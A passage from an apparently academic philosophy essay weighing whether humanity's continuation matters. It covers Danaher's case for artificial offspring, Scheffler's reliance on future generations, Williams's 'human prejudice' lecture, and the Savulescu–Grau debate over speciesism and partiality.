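The philosopher John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, thinks such machines could do as well as human descendants, or better. He accepts Scheffler's claim that our lives get some of their meaning from the lives that will follow, and adds that we have reason to better secure whatever gives our lives meaning. Artificial offspring could be free of disease, less prone to weakness of will, and able to cross interstellar space without food or oxygen. He concludes that we have reason to create them because they would be more likely than biological children to carry on our projects for a very long time.

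Danaher argues that our successors don't have to be biologically human. In the infertile world, people despair at the absence of other people's children as well as their own, so their despair can't be about a genetic tie to themselves. He thinks they miss beings who think and value roughly as we do, and who would continue to seek knowledge, make art and relieve suffering. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because someone may not care whose children are born and still want them to be human.

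To test his view, Danaher changes the asteroid case. Suppose the next generation will consist entirely of artificial beings like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and that a disaster will wipe them out thirty days after your death. He expects you to feel as much despair as in the original case. Perhaps you would, but people can despair at losing something that was not their first choice. A childless man who has left everything to his nephew will be devastated if the nephew dies, but he may still wish he'd had a son. To find out whether machines are as good as human descendants, we would have to ask people to choose between them.

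The effect of machine successors also varies from project to project. The table assumes that humans die out comfortably in every case.

| Project | Nobody follows | The machines of Future C follow | The machines of Future D follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing cancer | Helps only the last patients | Helps only the last patients, unless the machines get cancer | The same as in C |
| Proving theorems | May still be worth doing for its own sake | Others can use and extend the proofs | Others can use them if they care about mathematics |
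| Writing a novel for later readers | Fails | Succeeds if the machines can appreciate it | Probably fails |
| Keeping a language alive | Fails | Succeeds in part, since the machines can speak it | Probably fails |
| Having great-grandchildren | Fails | Fails, unless artificial descendants count | Fails |
| Relieving a friend's pain | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Cancer research is Scheffler's main example, and Danaher mentions it too, but Danaher's artificial offspring would not keep it worthwhile, because machines without human diseases have no use for a cure. The healthier and tougher we make our successors, the less they will need from our doctors and engineers. Danaher could reply that the researchers wanted a world without cancer all along. They may be glad of that outcome, but it wouldn't make their work useful again.

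The novelist also needs readers who can be moved. Danaher says that we should worry no more about artificial offspring being unconscious than about future humans being unconscious, because in both cases we can only judge by behaviour. That seems wrong, because other humans also have brains like mine.

Another objection is that many of our values make sense only for vulnerable creatures. It is hard to see what courage or consolation would mean to a being that nothing could harm. Danaher answers that artificial offspring could still suffer accidents, attacks and power failures. He also thinks that knowledge, art and the relief of suffering don't depend much on having a biological body. This second point is more convincing for knowledge than for art, because much art is about having a body.

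Danaher doubts that the troubles of some distant generation could undo the value of life today, but he treats longer-lasting successors as a hedge in case Johnston's Ponzi problem is real. He imagines humanity continuing to have biological children while also creating artificial successors, with due care over the danger from machines cleverer than we are. If we want somebody to carry on our projects, two lines of descent are safer than one, so his argument gives us a reason to add artificial descendants but no reason to end the human line.

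### Debts to the past

Scheffler describes people who belong to a tradition as custodians of values they inherited and will one day pass on. This suggests a reason to continue based on what earlier generations did. They planted slow-growing trees, drained marshes and died in wars, partly for people they would never meet. A later generation that freely decided to be the last might seem to betray its predecessors.

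If Scheffler is right that events after our death can matter to us, the hopes of the dead may have some claim on us even though the dead can't feel betrayed, but what that claim requires is harder to say. Someone who inherits a farm that his ancestors cleared probably shouldn't burn it down for fun, but he isn't obliged to have a son to leave it to. Earlier generations also hoped that their descendants would keep their religion and obey their kings, and we don't think we wrong them by doing neither. Gratitude may give us a reason not to waste what they left us, but we would need a further argument to show that humanity must go on.

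What their sacrifices require may also depend on whom they meant to benefit. Scientists who worked on a vaccine wanted to stop people from catching a disease, and that aim would still be met if there were no people left to catch it. Those who fought to preserve their nation wanted it to have a future, and machines that spoke its language would only partly fulfil that hope.

### Importance to us

Bernard Williams makes the best-known case for giving weight to the human point of view in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published after his death. He argues that humans are neither important nor unimportant from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. On his account, people who feel insignificant when they think about the size of the galaxy are imagining a test that doesn't exist.

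Humans can still be important from a human point of view. Someone who gives them special weight need only claim that they are "more important to us", not that they matter more than other creatures absolutely. Even someone who believes in stance-independent value could think that humans have good reason to care especially about one another, as friends do.

Critics call this attitude *speciesism*, which means giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. The psychologist Lucius Caviola notes that people also rank other animals, putting dogs above pigs and cats above rats. These rankings seem to reflect which animals people keep as pets rather than how much each animal can suffer.

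The philosopher Peter Singer argues that speciesism is a prejudice like racism or sexism. He thinks that how wrong it is to kill a creature depends on its own mental powers, such as self-awareness and rationality, and not on its species. On this view, the machines of Future C could have as strong a claim to life as we do. Williams asks why these powers should count when being human does not. If they count because we care about them, then being human should count too, because we also care about that. If they count because the universe is better for containing them, we are again appealing to importance from a cosmic point of view. Singer answers that suffering is what ultimately matters, and that self-aware beings can suffer in special ways.

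Williams also thinks the comparison with racism fails. Racists who had to defend themselves usually claimed that their victims were less intelligent or less moral, which was false and convenient. People who hear that there are human beings in a burning building send help at once, without feeling they need a further reason of this kind. The comparison also fails because the only question about other animals is how we should treat them, since they can't ask us to justify ourselves. A white man who thought the only question about black people was how whites should treat them would already be prejudiced.

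That last difference disappears when the other party can argue, as the machines of Future C could. They could ask why they count for less than humans, criticise the answer and form their own opinion about how to treat us. "Because you aren't human" is a much weaker answer to someone who can understand it and object. Williams saw this problem with intelligent aliens. He wrote that anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the difficulty.

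### Savulescu and the silicon neighbours

Savulescu criticised Williams in an essay on what we would owe to radically enhanced humans and other posthuman beings. Christopher Grau discusses the criticism in detail and defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016). Savulescu regards species as morally arbitrary because membership depends only on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He asks us to imagine discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. He expects we wouldn't much mind, and concludes that species can't be what matters to us.

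Grau replies that Williams means the everyday concept of a human being, which is much older than genetics. Neighbours who had always lived among us would fall under that concept whatever their chemistry. This defends Williams well, but it makes his argument less useful to anyone who objects to machine successors. If silicon neighbours count as human because they share our lives, then machines that people had brought up and lived with might count too, and loyalty to humanity might cover them. The machines of Future D almost certainly wouldn't count.

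Savulescu also argues that we really care about mental powers, because we let patients die when severe brain damage has destroyed theirs. Grau answers that we don't eat our dead, although they have no mental powers left. Together, the two practices suggest that people care about both minds and human beings, so neither practice shows that one concern is really just the other.

Savulescu and Williams also disagree about what gives a person a reason to act. Savulescu thinks the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care about it, while Williams held that a person's reasons must connect with something that could motivate them. Grau points out that even if Savulescu is right, there might also be a reason to care about humanity that holds whether or not we already do. But somebody would have to argue for that reason, and it would no longer hold only from the human point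 of view.

Williams had a further argument against judging everything impartially. Some utilitarians appeal to an ideal observer who takes on all the world's suffering equally. Williams thought that anyone who did this, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu objected that their observer would also take account of happiness. Grau doubts that this would be much comfort, and compares the issue to the question in *The Brothers Karamazov* of whether to accept a happy world that depends on torturing one child.

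But an impartial judge doesn't have to feel everything she takes into account. Williams shows that no sane person could live like the ideal observer. That is a good reason not to demand that anyone live that way, but a weaker reason to ignore impartial considerations when deciding something as large as the future of a civilisation.

### The well-meaning aliens

Williams tests loyalty to humanity with a story about benevolent aliens. They are reasonable, fairly good-looking and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much cultural independence leads to trouble, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. The machines of Future B could be just like these aliens, except that they would not come from space.

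Some humans would collaborate with the aliens, and others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would appeal to an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to one's species, much like a Basque separatist's loyalty to the Basques. We seldom have to state this idea because no other creature on earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

In Williams's worse version of the story, the aliens study our history and conclude, without malice, that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. People who reject every prejudice in favour of humans might have to agree. If they were reluctant, they couldn't be sure that their reluctance wasn't another prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

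The story shows that loyalty to humanity makes sense, and most readers will feel drawn to it. But a person who refuses to be killed doesn't need to appeal to loyalty to her species. She can defend her own life and her children's, and she could object just as strongly if the aliens planned to kill some other peaceful species. The story is also less relevant to Shiller's proposal, in which nobody attacks anyone and people freely choose to have artificial children, so the two sides may be members of the same family.

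Loyalties can be understandable and still be wrong. Williams himself mentions the lies and violence that often accompany appeals to ethnic loyalty. The course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* raise the further question of which group loyalties are acceptable, and make the point that people who side with other animals are taking a human point of view too. This is a strong reply, because even if there is no cosmic point of view, Williams's critics can still say, as human beings, that humans ought to care less about species.

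### Family, permission and duty

If two girls are drowning and a father can save only one, he may save his own daughter. He doesn't have to think she is worth more, and he can accept that the other girl's father should save his own daughter instead. Partiality towards humanity could work the same way. It would let humans put humans first without claiming that machines matter less, and it would let machines favour machines.

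The comparison is imperfect because the father has brought his daughter up, while nobody has met more than a tiny fraction of humanity. Loyalty to a country is a closer comparison, because it also extends to strangers, but it is more controversial than a parent's love. Partiality also has limits. The father may save his daughter first, but he may not push the other girl under to do it. Likewise, partiality could hardly entitle humans to enslave or destroy conscious machines that already existed.

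It could more easily excuse humans for keeping a share of the world's resources than for keeping all of them. In the example with 100 units, keeping everything for humans sacrificed a hundred times as much well-being as keeping 1 unit. Most people would let a parent spend a little more on her own child than an impartial observer would recommend, but far fewer would let her do so if others lost a hundred times as much.

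The comparison gives people a *permission* to favour their own, but it doesn't establish a *duty* to continue the species. A couple may have a biological child even if an artificial one would live better. If they have no children, they haven't neglected anyone, and a family can die out without anybody having done wrong. Partiality towards existing humans is therefore a strong reason not to kill or dispossess them, but on its own it doesn't forbid a generation from dying out peacefully.

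Scheffler's cases may help to show that there is a duty to continue humanity. If many people's projects depend on there being future generations, then a society that chose to stop having children would take something important from members who wanted it to continue. But no single couple's decision has this effect, and few people think that a scientist's need for future patients obliges a stranger to become pregnant. At most, people might share a duty to make it possible for those who want children to have them, for example by making sure they can afford to. This duty would also require much less once enough people no longer cared whether humanity continued, or were content with machine descendants.

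### What people's judgments can show

All these arguments rely on how people would react to imagined cases. Scheffler admits that such predictions are unreliable and impossible to verify. By "we" he means himself and whoever else shares his attitudes, and he begins with people who don't believe in a personal afterlife. He also admits that novelists have no special authority on how people would react. James's despairing characters are believable, but a last generation that looked after one another and gardened would be believable too.

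Someone who says that human extinction would be terrible may be objecting to violent deaths, to lonely old people, to the loss of the good lives that nobody will live, or to the absence of human beings as such. To separate these objections, we have to change one feature of the case at a time, as Scheffler does when he replaces the asteroid with infertility. Suppose a person rates the badness of a peaceful extinction with no successors at 9 out of 10, and that of the same extinction followed by the machines of Future C at 6. The machines seem to make up for about a third of what she minds. The remaining 6 may come partly from caring about humans in particular and partly from doubting that the machines are conscious. To tell these apart, we would have to ask her again after telling her to assume that the machines are conscious.

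Such answers are direct evidence that humanity matters *to us*, because that claim is about what people care about. They are much weaker evidence that humanity is valuable whether or not we care about it, since people are hardly neutral judges of their own importance. If the machines of Future D rated their own survival highly, we wouldn't treat that as proof that their survival was valuable independently of their opinion.

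The majority's reaction also cannot show that a person who feels calm about the infertile world is mistaken, but it can give him a reason to prevent that world. If Scheffler is right about how most people would react, the calm person would have to live among neighbours who had lost much of what made their lives worth living.
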